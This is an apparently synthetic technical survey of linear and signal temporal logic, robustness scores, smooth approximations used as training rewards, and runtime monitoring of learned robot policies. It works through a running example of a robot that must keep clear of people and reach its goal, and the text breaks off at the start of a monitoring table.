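# Quantitative temporal logic for monitoring and shaping the behaviour of learned agents

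## Trajectories, policies and the logics that describe them

Temporal logic is a branch of logic for statements about how things unfold over time, such as that a condition always holds, that an event eventually happens, or that one condition lasts until another begins. Computer scientists began using it in the 1970s to state what a program must do over its whole run, and engineers later extended it to physical quantities such as voltage, speed and distance. Researchers in robotics and machine learning now apply it to agents that learn their behaviour rather than having it programmed by hand. They can write a requirement such as "reach the charger within ten seconds and always stay half a metre from people" as a formula, and a program can check any run of the agent against it.

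### Policies, rewards and the trouble with history

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. A learned policy is usually a neural network whose behaviour results from training. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for distrusting such networks: they are hard to interpret and often generalise badly to situations unlike those in their training. These problems are much of the reason for specifying the required behaviour separately from the network that is supposed to produce it.

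The standard model of an agent whose actions have uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) defines it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and P gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The reward r is a number the agent receives for taking an action in a state, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

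One run of the agent produces a trajectory (or trace), the sequence of states it passes through. A temporal formula is true or false of a single trajectory. When chance affects the runs, one policy can produce many different trajectories, so the natural measure of a policy is its satisfaction probability, the chance that a trajectory it produces satisfies the formula. Classical program verification is stricter. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of sequences, and a program has the property only if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set.

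In an MDP, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Whether an agent meets a requirement, however, often depends on earlier events. Suppose a rule forbids a robot from entering a corridor once an alarm has sounded. If the robot enters at step 12, its position alone does not show whether it has broken the rule, because that depends on whether the alarm has already sounded. Requirements about deadlines or the order of visits also depend on history, which is why Jagabathula and colleagues call signal temporal logic "inherently non-Markovian".

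The solution is to put the relevant part of the past into the state. One option is to store a window of recent states, but this soon makes the state very large. Jagabathula and colleagues add only the current time, which is enough because they first convert the formula into a region that moves with time, built so that any trajectory staying inside it satisfies the formula. Without this conversion, the current time would not show whether the robot had already visited its goal. A more general solution is to add a small memory derived from the formula itself.

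### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses propositions, statements that are true or false at each step. A labelling function maps each state of the agent's world to the set of propositions true in it. In an example from Manganaris and colleagues, a robot is in an office building, and the propositions record which room it is in and whether the conference room is busy. The label of a state might be {storage room, conference room busy}. In a simulator the labelling function can be a simple lookup. On a real robot it may be a vision system, and a formula about people then applies to whatever that system marks as people.

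LTL builds formulas from propositions by a short grammar:

$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid X\varphi \mid \varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$$

Here p is any proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". X φ ("next") holds at a step if φ holds at the following step. φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") holds if φ₂ holds now or at some later step and φ₁ holds at every step before that. The two most used operators are abbreviations. F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always") is short for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ holds now and at every later step.

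The logic dates from 1977, when Pnueli, in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed F and G for reasoning about programs that run concurrently, partly with operating systems in mind. Earlier accounts of correctness had compared a program's output with its input, which is of little use for a program that is never supposed to stop. For such a program, one can instead use the formula G(request → F grant), where → means "implies", to require that whenever a request arrives, the system grants it then or later.

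For the office robot, Manganaris and colleagues combine several requirements, in substance these:

$$GF\,\text{office}_1 \;\wedge\; GF\,\text{office}_2 \;\wedge\; G(\text{busy} \rightarrow \neg\text{conference}) \;\wedge\; F\,\text{break}$$

The robot must visit each office infinitely often, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. GF ("always eventually") expresses the first requirement by specifying that, at every step, there will be another visit to each office.

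That reading needs an infinite trajectory, but a robot's trajectory ends when it is switched off. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi studied the same formulas on finite trajectories. The grammar is unchanged, but F φ now means that φ holds at some step up to and including the last, G φ means that it holds at every step to the end, and X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step. They found that GF φ, "always eventually φ", then means only that φ holds at the last step, since no later step remains in which it could hold. Applied to a single shift of the office robot, the first two clauses would require it to finish in both offices at once. G(request → F grant) keeps its meaning. Anyone who applies a formula from the infinite setting to an episode of fixed length has to check whether its meaning changes.

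### From formula to automaton

A program can evaluate a formula on a trajectory without storing the whole trajectory, because every finite-trace LTL formula translates into an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (*DeepDFA*, 2026). In the standard definition, given in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), the automaton has a finite set of states Q, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that maps the current automaton state and the current step's label to the next automaton state. A trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in an accepting state after reading the last label.

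The proposition *clear* means that nobody is closer than half a metre to the robot, and *goal* means that the robot is within half a metre of its destination. An automaton for the formula G clear ∧ F goal needs three states.

| Automaton state | Next, if not clear | Next, if clear but not at goal | Next, if clear and at goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Failed | Waiting | Reached |
| Reached (accepting) | Failed | Reached | Reached |
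| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

While a robot approaches its goal without crowding anyone, the automaton stays in "waiting", and it moves to "reached" when the robot arrives. If the robot later crowds someone, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there. However long the trajectory, these three states are enough to record everything about the past that affects the verdict. Pairing the automaton's state with the agent's own adds the memory that the MDP lacked, which makes a history-dependent requirement Markovian. The same construction is used again with training rewards.

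Infinite trajectories have no last step at which to check for acceptance, so a Büchi automaton accepts a trajectory if its run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Automata are somewhat more expressive than LTL. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of sequences of even length, which a two-state automaton can recognise but no finite-trace LTL formula can define.

### Signal temporal logic

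Pnueli raised the question of whether a system would respond within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, but deliberately set it aside. For a physical machine, that is often the question that matters. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* that "eventually" alone puts no bound on the wait, so a response can satisfy the requirement and still come too late to be useful.

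Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004, for checking simulated traces of continuous signals. It differs from LTL in two respects. The smallest parts of a formula are predicates, tests of whether some real quantity computed from the state is at or above a threshold. And the temporal operators carry time windows:

$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid h(x) \ge 0 \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$$

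The function h computes the quantity minus the threshold. F with window [a,b] means that φ holds at some time between a and b from now, and G with the same window means that φ holds throughout it. In a later account, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković use the logic to express a stabilisation requirement on a circuit. The signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must fall below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. The second part of the requirement nests an "always" inside an "eventually". Because both operators have windows, the nested formula keeps its meaning on a finite trace, provided the trace is long enough to contain those windows.

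Conventions vary despite the common notation, above all for "until". Suppose a robot must keep its gripper closed until a cup is on the shelf at some time between seconds 5 and 10. The definition of Maler and Ničković requires the gripper to stay closed from just after the start, while that of Jagabathula and colleagues requires this only from second 5. A robot that opens its gripper at second 3 and closes it again therefore fails under the first definition but can pass under the second.

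STL was made for continuous time, but learned policies mostly act in discrete steps, so its time windows then count steps. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) defines them as ranges of whole numbers. In discrete time, windows make formulas shorter but don't let them express anything new. For example, "within two to three steps" can be written by applying "next" either two or three times and joining the two cases with "or".

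The running example from here on is a robot that acts over five steps, numbered 0 to 4. It must always keep a clearance of at least 0.5 m from people, and at some step it must be within 0.5 m of its goal. With c for the clearance and d for the distance to the goal, both in metres, the formula is

$$\varphi = G_{[0,\,4]}(c - 0.5 \ge 0) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,\,4]}(0.5 - d \ge 0)$$

Here is one trajectory that satisfies it:

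| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance c (m) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Distance to goal d (m) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The clearance never drops below 0.7 m, and the robot comes within range of its goal at the last step. The two thresholds act as a labelling function, turning distances into *clear* and *goal*, and the three-state automaton above gives the same verdict on these five steps. The true-or-false verdict omits how narrowly the robot succeeded, which STL measures with a signed number called robustness.

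### Safety, liveness and deadlines

One half of the example is a safety property and the other is a liveness property, terms Lamport introduced in 1977. A safety property states what a program is allowed to do, and a liveness property states what it must eventually do. Lamport gave an exact definition of safety in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider gave one of liveness in 1985 (Lamport, 2024, *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*).

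A requirement is a safety property if every infinite trajectory that violates it has a finite prefix whose every continuation also violates it. "Always clear" is a safety property, since one step at 0.4 m violates it however the run continues. A requirement is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be extended to a trajectory that satisfies it. "Eventually at the goal", with no deadline, is a liveness property, because the robot might still arrive after a million steps of wandering.

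Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety property S contains every trajectory whose prefixes can all be extended to trajectories in P. The liveness property L contains every trajectory that is in P or outside S. The trajectories in both S and L are exactly those in P. The standard example of a property that combines safety and liveness is "φ₁ until φ₂", which requires φ₁ to hold until φ₂ does (safety) and φ₂ to hold eventually (liveness).

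The definitions count any sequence of states as a possible continuation, including sequences that are physically impossible. A robot with a dead battery five metres from its goal has therefore not yet violated "eventually at the goal". Concluding that it will requires a model of what the robot can still do, which the formula does not include.

A deadline changes the classification. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observed that a response due within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, and attributed this to time moving on by itself. In the running example, if the robot has not come within 0.5 m of its goal by the end of step 4, no continuation can satisfy the formula. A finite prefix can therefore violate either half of the formula, and five recorded steps are always enough for a verdict. However, somebody has to choose the deadline, and a robot that arrives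 at step 5 fails even if it kept well clear of everyone.

### Four uses of one formula

The simplest use of a formula is to judge a finished run by checking whether its trajectory satisfies the formula. Developers check many simulated runs this way before a system exists in hardware, but the results cover only the runs they tried.

Watching a live run is harder because the trajectory is incomplete. After step 2 in the table, the robot has kept its distance but has not reached its goal, so the verdict is still open. If the clearance had been 0.4 m at that step, the verdict would already be final. A runtime monitor reports such findings as they arise and leaves the response to a human operator or another layer of control, as Bartocci and colleagues describe.

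A developer can also use the formula to define rewards for training. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) describes several such rewards, including ones given when an automaton accepts and extra ones for getting closer to acceptance. Unlike judging or monitoring, training changes the policy to fit the formula, even where the formula differs from what its author intended.

Finally, a formula can restrict actions. A shield blocks or replaces an action before the robot takes it, such as a step that would bring it within 0.5 m of a person. Shields can be used during training as well as afterwards. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) enforces STL requirements throughout training, while the policy is still exploring and is least reliable. A shield needs some prediction of where an action would lead, whereas evaluating a finished trajectory does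 not.

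## How a formula becomes a number

Two signals can satisfy the same requirement even though one is closer to violating it. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) show this with the rule that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Both of their signals satisfy the rule, but one does so by such a small margin that bounded random noise is enough to make it fail.

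### The recursive definition

The usual definition of robustness comes from Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, who reformulated the earlier one of Fainekos and Pappas. It works from the innermost parts of the formula outwards. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ on a given trajectory, starting from time t:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(h(x)\ge 0,\;t) &= h(x_t)\\
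\rho(\neg\varphi,\;t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\;t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2,\;t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\;t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\;t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\varphi_1U_{[a,b]}\varphi_2,\;t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\min_{t''\in[t,\,t')}\rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big)
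\end{aligned}
$$

A predicate's value is its margin, the signed distance of the measured quantity from its threshold. "Not" changes the sign. "And" takes the minimum of its parts' values, and "always" takes the minimum across time steps. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum. "φ₁ until φ₂" takes the minimum of φ₂'s value at each candidate moment t′ and φ₁'s values before t′, then the maximum of these results over all t′. If every margin were replaced by +1 when its predicate is true and −1 when it is false, the same rules would give the ordinary true-or-false verdict.

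Here is a second run of the robot that must always keep 0.5 m from people and must at some step be within 0.5 m of its goal:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance c (m) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Safety margin c − 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Distance to goal d (m) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Goal margin 0.5 − d | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

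"Always" takes the smallest safety margin, 0.1. "Eventually" takes the largest goal margin, 0.3. "And" takes the smaller of these two, so the whole formula has robustness 0.1. The run in the previous section also has robustness 0.1, but there the lower value comes from the goal part, which scores 0.1 because that robot stopped 0.4 m short of the goal. Its safety part scores 0.2. The total alone doesn't show which robot passed close to a person.

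*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) gives an algorithm for calculating the number, with a running time that grows linearly with the length of the signal. The algorithm needs the finished signal. While a run is still in progress, a monitor can generally give only an interval of possible values.

### What the sign and the size guarantee

Robustness is sound, meaning that a trajectory satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of zero can occur in either case. If a robot is exactly 0.5 m from a person, the predicate "at least 0.5 m" and its negation both have robustness zero, though only one is true. Fainekos and Pappas therefore leave zero undecided, while other papers settle it by convention.

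A trajectory can also change by any amount less than the size of this number without changing its verdict. Fainekos and Pappas define the robustness degree of a trajectory as its distance from the nearest trajectory with the opposite verdict, where the distance between two trajectories is the largest gap between them at any one moment. The degree is the radius of the widest tube around the trajectory inside which every other trajectory gets the same verdict. Computing it directly would require the whole set of satisfying trajectories, which is usually impossible to write down. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the recursive rules give a value no larger in size than the true degree, so the computed tube is safe to rely on, though it is sometimes narrower than it could be.

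In one of their examples, a signal stays at 0, and the formula requires it always to lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction. Each range alone leaves room for a move of only 1, and the computed value is the maximum of the two, which is also 1. The gap comes from "or" and "eventually". For a satisfied formula built only from plain predicates, "and" and "always", the computed value equals the true degree.

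Fainekos and Pappas measure each predicate as a distance in the space of states. Donzé and Maler allow any function h, so their theorem gives a weaker guarantee, that the verdict stays the same as long as every predicate's value changes by less than the robustness. How much the state can change within that limit depends on h. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that robustness is Lipschitz continuous if all the predicate functions are, meaning that a change in the state changes the score by at most a fixed multiple of that change. In the running example, an error of 5 cm in the robot's position changes the clearance by at most 5 cm. If the person's position is also off by 5 cm, the clearance can change by 10 cm, so a safety margin of 0.1 m covers errors of just under 5 cm in each. Writing the goal predicate as 0.25 − d² ≥ 0 would leave its truth unchanged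 but turn the final margin of 0.3 into 0.21, which is no longer in metres.

The tube surrounds the trajectory that the robot actually followed. It doesn't guarantee that the robot would still satisfy the formula after a push at step 1, because the physics and the policy's reaction may carry the robot far from that trajectory by step 4. Fainekos and Pappas use a separate bound, δ, on how far disturbed runs can stray from the original run. If the original's robustness is above δ, all of these runs satisfy the formula. For a neural-network policy, the difficult part is establishing δ, which can't be derived from the robustness value.

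Sampling leaves a similar gap, because the robot might come closer to a person between two recorded steps than at either of them. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which a result for the sampled run also holds for the continuous one. The main condition is that the signal can't change between samples by more than the computed margin. The robot's clearance changes by up to 0.4 m from one step to the next, so a margin of 0.1 m at five samples is weak evidence about the moments between them.

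### Shadowing

Suppose the robot improves its last step and stops exactly on the goal. Its goal margin rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but the score stays at 0.1 because the safety part is still the smaller of the two. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem. Of the ten distances in the table, only the clearance at step 2 affects the score. Raising that clearance margin to 0.3 would raise the score to 0.3 and tie it with the clearance margin at step 1 and the goal margin at step 4. After that, the score would rise only if all three margins rose.

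A learner that tries random variations of its behaviour therefore gets no reward for most improvements. A learner that follows gradients has a similar difficulty, because nine of the ten derivatives are zero. At a tie, the derivative does not exist.

Shadowing also occurs across time. A robot that passes a person once at 0.4 m has a safety robustness of −0.1, and so does a robot that stays at 0.4 m for all five steps.

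### Smooth approximations and their errors

Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, needed derivatives because their algorithm shifts each sampled trajectory a short way towards higher robustness and then fits the policy to the shifted ones. They replaced the minimum and maximum with log-sum-exp approximations:

$$
\text{softmin}(x_1,\dots,x_N) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_i e^{-\beta x_i},\qquad
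\text{softmax}(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_i e^{\beta x_i}
$$

The sharpness β sets how closely the smooth approximations follow the exact functions. With β = 10, the two parts of the robot's formula, which score 0.1 and 0.3, combine to about 0.087. With β = 1 they combine to about −0.50, so a trajectory that satisfies the formula is scored as a clear violation.

The soft minimum of N numbers falls below the true minimum by at most (ln N)/β. To be certain that a margin of 0.1 keeps its sign through a two-part "and", β has to be at least about 7. Smoothing the "always" as well raises this to about 23 over five steps and about 76 over 1,000 steps. The required β grows slowly, but each increase brings the soft minimum closer to the true minimum and so brings back the shadowing.

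The soft maximum errs in the other direction and can be positive even when every margin is negative. If the goal margins at two steps are −0.1 and −0.3, the robot never reaches the goal, but the soft maximum with β = 1 is about +0.50. This can happen even at β = 10. Three steps spent 0.6 m from the goal have margins of −0.1 each and a soft maximum of about +0.01, so waiting just outside the goal scores as reaching it. A positive soft minimum still proves that an "and" holds, and a negative soft maximum still proves that an "or" fails. If a formula mixes "and" with "or", the sign of its score alone doesn't prove whether the formula holds.

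At a finite sharpness, the smoothed and exact scores do not generally have the same optimum, although Li and colleagues state that they do. Suppose a robot with a safety margin of x can have a goal margin of at most 1 − 2x. The exact minimum of the two margins is highest at x = 1/3, where they are equal, while the soft minimum with β = 10 is highest near x = 0.31. This small shift vanishes as β grows.

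Plain averaging is also smooth, but it fails in a simpler way. It can give a positive score to a run that broke the safety rule. If the robot passes a person at 0.4 m and still reaches its goal, the safety part of the formula scores −0.1 and the goal part scores 0.3, so their average is +0.1.

### Trading soundness against smoothness

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no rule for "and" can be sound, smooth and idempotent at once. A rule is idempotent if combining a value with itself returns that value. Their proof considers the "and" of two parts. If the first part is zero and the second is positive, the total must be zero, because it changes sign when the first part does. The total is therefore flat along that edge, up to the point where both parts are zero, and by the same argument it is flat along the other edge. A smooth function that is flat in both directions at a point is also flat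 along the diagonal there. But idempotence requires two parts of size ε to give ε, which is a slope of 1 along the diagonal.

Researchers have given up different properties in response. Arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness, which Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta proposed in 2019, keeps soundness. If all M parts are positive, it multiplies the values 1 + ρᵢ, takes the M-th root and subtracts 1. Otherwise it averages the parts, counting positive ones as zero. (Varnai and Dimarogonas print a formula that keeps the positive parts instead, which would contradict the soundness they credit it with.) But the score is discontinuous. With a goal margin of 0.3, it falls to about 0.14 as the safety margin shrinks towards zero, then drops to 0 when the safety margin reaches zero.

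Varnai and Dimarogonas propose a weighted average of their own that stays continuous. When all parts are positive, it is

$$
\frac{\sum_i \rho_i\,w_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\nu\,\frac{\rho_i-\rho_{\min}}{\rho_{\min}}\right)
$$

so that parts far above the smallest count for little. When the smallest part is negative, the rule first turns every part into a negative number and then averages in a similar way, which preserves soundness. Its slope is continuous except where two parts tie for the minimum.

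Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, give up soundness instead. Their summation-subtraction rule adds the n parts, subtracts a penalty for the gap δ between the largest and smallest, and divides by n:

$$
\frac{\sum_i\rho_i-\delta\,\operatorname{erf}(\mu\delta)}{n}
$$

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 for positive inputs. A smooth approximation also replaces δ. When there are two parts and μ is very large, the rule is the ordinary minimum. Singh and Saha use μ = 0.3, which makes the rule close to a plain average when the gaps are small.

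The table applies each rule to the robot's safety and goal parts, for the run above and two variants of it.

| Rule for "and" | Original run (0.1, 0.3) | Stops on the goal (0.1, 0.5) | Passes at 0.4 m (−0.1, 0.3) | Sound | Smooth | Free of shadowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | −0.1000 | Yes | No | No |
| Soft minimum, β = 10 | 0.087 | 0.098 | −0.102 | No | Yes | Partly |
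| Plain average | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.196 | 0.285 | −0.050 | Yes | No, jumps at zero | Yes, if all parts hold |
| Weighted average, ν = 3 | 0.1005 | 0.1000 | −0.1000 | Yes | Except at ties | Near ties only |
| Summation-subtraction, μ = 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.073 | No | Yes | Yes |

With the weighted average, stopping exactly on the goal lowers the score slightly. Varnai and Dimarogonas point out that any rule with all the properties they require must have some reversal of this kind. Their test for shadowing applies only at points where all parts are equal, and away from such points an improvement can leave the score unchanged or even lower it slightly. The soft minimum passes this test, although Singh and Saha list it as failing.

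Varnai and Dimarogonas compared three of these rules on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two small circular regions, visiting each within every four-second window. The task has two candidate solutions, and the robot's speed limit makes one of them impossible. They trained with a method that samples variations of a controller and favours the better ones, under three levels of built-in guidance towards the right solution, with 25 runs for each combination. The percentages are the runs that ended in the feasible solution:

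| Rule | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Weighted average, ν = 3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Where the weighted average succeeded, it satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the minimum. Without guidance it succeeded less often, in 15 runs against 21, but that gap could be due to chance. The authors attribute AGM's poor results to its jumps and to its large rewards for improving parts that already hold. These results all come from one small task. AGM has done better in planning, where a program searches for a trajectory without training a policy. *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) describes a wheeled robot that had to visit two regions and avoid an obstacle. A planner using the minimum stayed at a score of about −0.35, and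 two using AGM reached 0.93 and 0.95. The signs of these scores can be compared because both measures are sound, but their sizes cannot.

Singh and Saha argue that a reward does not need soundness. Training looks for the behaviour with the highest score, and a formula too strict to satisfy can still lead to good behaviour. They trained simulated walking and swimming robots on six standard tasks and tested the resulting controllers with 100 random seeds each. Robots trained with their rule travelled farthest on all six tasks. The humanoid, for example, covered 26.8 m, compared with 6.7 m when trained with the ordinary minimum. But most of the formulas require only a modest speed, so the extra distance is more than they require. On the five tasks with a safety clause, the average margin, measured with the ordinary minimum, was lower with the new rule on three, equal on one and 0.01 higher on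 one. The results are strong evidence that the rule produces faster robots, but they show little gain in satisfying the formulas.

### Differentiating through a formula

Every rule so far is a chain of simple operations on numbers, so standard machine-learning software can compute its derivatives automatically. A tool called STLCG turns an STL formula into a computation graph, the record of operations that such software traces backwards to compute derivatives. If the simulator is also differentiable, the software can differentiate the score through the trajectory with respect to the policy's weights.

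STLCG works through the time steps one after another, which is slow on hardware built for parallel work. *STLCG++* (2025) computes the values for all starting times at once, using masking, a technique borrowed from transformer networks. To evaluate "always clear for this step and the next" in the running example, the program copies the five safety margins into a square array with one row for each starting time. A mask of ones and zeros keeps only the two entries in each row's window, and the program overwrites the rest with a very large number that can never be the minimum. Taking the minimum of every row at once gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 for the first four starting times. "Eventually" uses a very large negative number instead, and "until" needs a three-dimensional mask. This method is faster but uses more memory, since the square array for a run of 1,000 steps has a million entries.

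Automatic differentiation does not prevent shadowing. With the exact minimum, the software correctly computes a derivative of zero for nearly every step, so a user who wants more informative gradients still has to choose one of the approximations and accept its errors.

### Metres against radians

The minimum compares numbers without regard to their units. Suppose the robot carries a tray that it must not tilt by more than 0.1 radians, and its worst tilt is 0.05 radians. The tilt margin is then 0.05, which is the smallest part, so the total falls from 0.1 to 0.05. In degrees, the same margin is about 2.9, and the total returns to 0.1. The formula is true either way, but the unit determines whether a learner can raise the total by steadying the tray or by keeping further from people.

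Singh and Saha give an example of this from their own tasks, in which a one-legged hopper has to exceed a speed of 0.5, keep its height above 0.7 and keep its body angle below 1 radian. The angle margin cannot exceed 1 and the hopper's size limits its height, but the speed margin can keep growing. The minimum of the three margins therefore depends mostly on the safety terms, height and angle, and going faster soon stops raising it.

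Soundness doesn't determine the scale of a margin, because multiplying a margin by any positive number leaves its sign unchanged. The scale invariance of the weighted average doesn't determine it either, because it applies only when every part is multiplied by the same factor. In *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, Curry and Speranzon (2026) normalise the robustness of a formula to between −1 and 1 before using it as a reward. This fixes the range of the reward, but a formula with several predicates also needs a common scale for their margins. One can divide each margin by a typical or largest value, so that a full margin counts as 1 in every unit, but someone then has to decide how many centimetres of clearance should count as much as a degree of tilt.

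### Margins in time

Robustness as defined so far measures changes in value but not in timing. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must become positive within a window and that all reach the same peak. One is positive for most of the window, another has only a brief spike, and the third turns positive just before the window closes. All three have the same robustness, although a slight delay would make the third fail.

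Donzé and Maler therefore define time robustness. For a single proposition at time t, the left time robustness is how long the proposition has already had its current truth value, with a plus sign if it is true and a minus sign if it is false. The right time robustness is how long it will keep that value, with the same sign. "And", "or" and the temporal operators use the same minima and maxima as before. A left value of s guarantees that the verdict will not change if events happen later by less than s, and a right value of s guarantees the same if they happen earlier by less than s.

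The robot's two runs both scored 0.1, but they differ in how much time they have to spare. In the run above, the robot is within range of its goal from step 3, so it could arrive one step later and still meet the deadline. In the previous section's run, it arrives at step 4 and has no time to spare. Requiring a larger margin in distance can also reduce the spare time. If the robot must come within 0.3 m of its goal, which is 0.2 m inside the threshold, the run above qualifies only at step 4 and has no spare time either.

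According to *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), Donzé and Maler neither analysed temporal robustness further nor used it to design controllers. In *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues train policies with it in two ways. One maximises the probability that a run tolerates a given delay. The other maximises the expected value of the worst ordinary robustness across all delays up to a limit.

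Some requirements concern total duration instead. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an electrical standard under which a generator's voltage may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for no more than 1.6 milliseconds in any minute, however the excesses are spread out. The paper adds an STL operator that requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within a window. Suppose the robot must keep a clearance of 0.7 m for at least three of its five steps. Its margins, from largest to smallest, are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The third largest is 0.2, so the requirement holds with 0.2 m to spare.

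Ordinary STL can express such requirements over a fixed number of discrete steps by listing every sufficient combination of steps, although Chen and colleagues hold that it cannot express these requirements. For three steps out of five, there are ten combinations. For a minute of voltage readings taken every tenth of a millisecond, the list would be far too long to write, so the operator is still a practical necessity.

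### Margin, probability and harm

Robustness is measured for a single trajectory, while satisfaction probability is a property of a policy, so a run with a margin of 0.1 may come from a policy that fails half the time. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes the robustness degree as the amount of noise that can be added to a signal before it changes whether the signal satisfies the formula. The probability of that much noise depends on the robot and its surroundings. A margin of 10 cm is generous for a robot that can locate itself to the nearest centimetre, but thin for one whose position estimate drifts by 20 cm.

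A more negative score also doesn't mean a worse outcome for anyone. Suppose one robot keeps well clear of people but gets no closer than 0.8 m to its goal, and another reaches the goal after passing 0.3 m from a person. The first has a robustness of −0.3 and the second −0.2, so missing the goal counts as a worse failure than passing too close to a person. The second robot's score would be the same whether it was carrying a towel or a pan of boiling water.

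## Watching a policy while it runs

A runtime monitor is a program that evaluates a formula on a trajectory as the agent produces it. Schirmer (2026), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, places monitoring between testing and formal verification. Testing covers the scenarios someone chose to try. Verification proves that every run of a model satisfies the formula, which is seldom feasible for a neural network acting in the physical world. A monitor checks only the run in progress and needs no access to the policy's weights.

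A monitor only reports, so it is useful only if it warns an operator, a backup controller or a shield early enough to act. Much of the research therefore concerns how soon a monitor can give a verdict and how reliable a verdict is when given before the run ends.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

*Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2026) defines three verdicts for a partial trajectory by considering every way the run could continue. The formula is satisfied if all continuations satisfy it, violated if none does, and undecided otherwise. An "always" clause can fail at any step but can't succeed until its window closes, and the reverse is true of "eventually".

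*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) refined these verdicts into an interval containing every robustness value the finished run could still have. For a step the monitor has already observed, both ends of a predicate's interval equal the measured margin. For a future step, the interval runs from the lowest to the highest margin the predicate can ever take. The usual rules for minimum and maximum then apply separately to the lower and upper ends, and "not" swaps the two ends and changes their signs.

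In the running example, distances cannot be negative. A future safety margin is therefore at least −0.5, and a future goal margin is at most 0.5. For the run that passed a person at 0.6 m and finished 0.2 m from its goal, the intervals develop like this:

| After step | Always clear | Eventually at goal | Whole formula |
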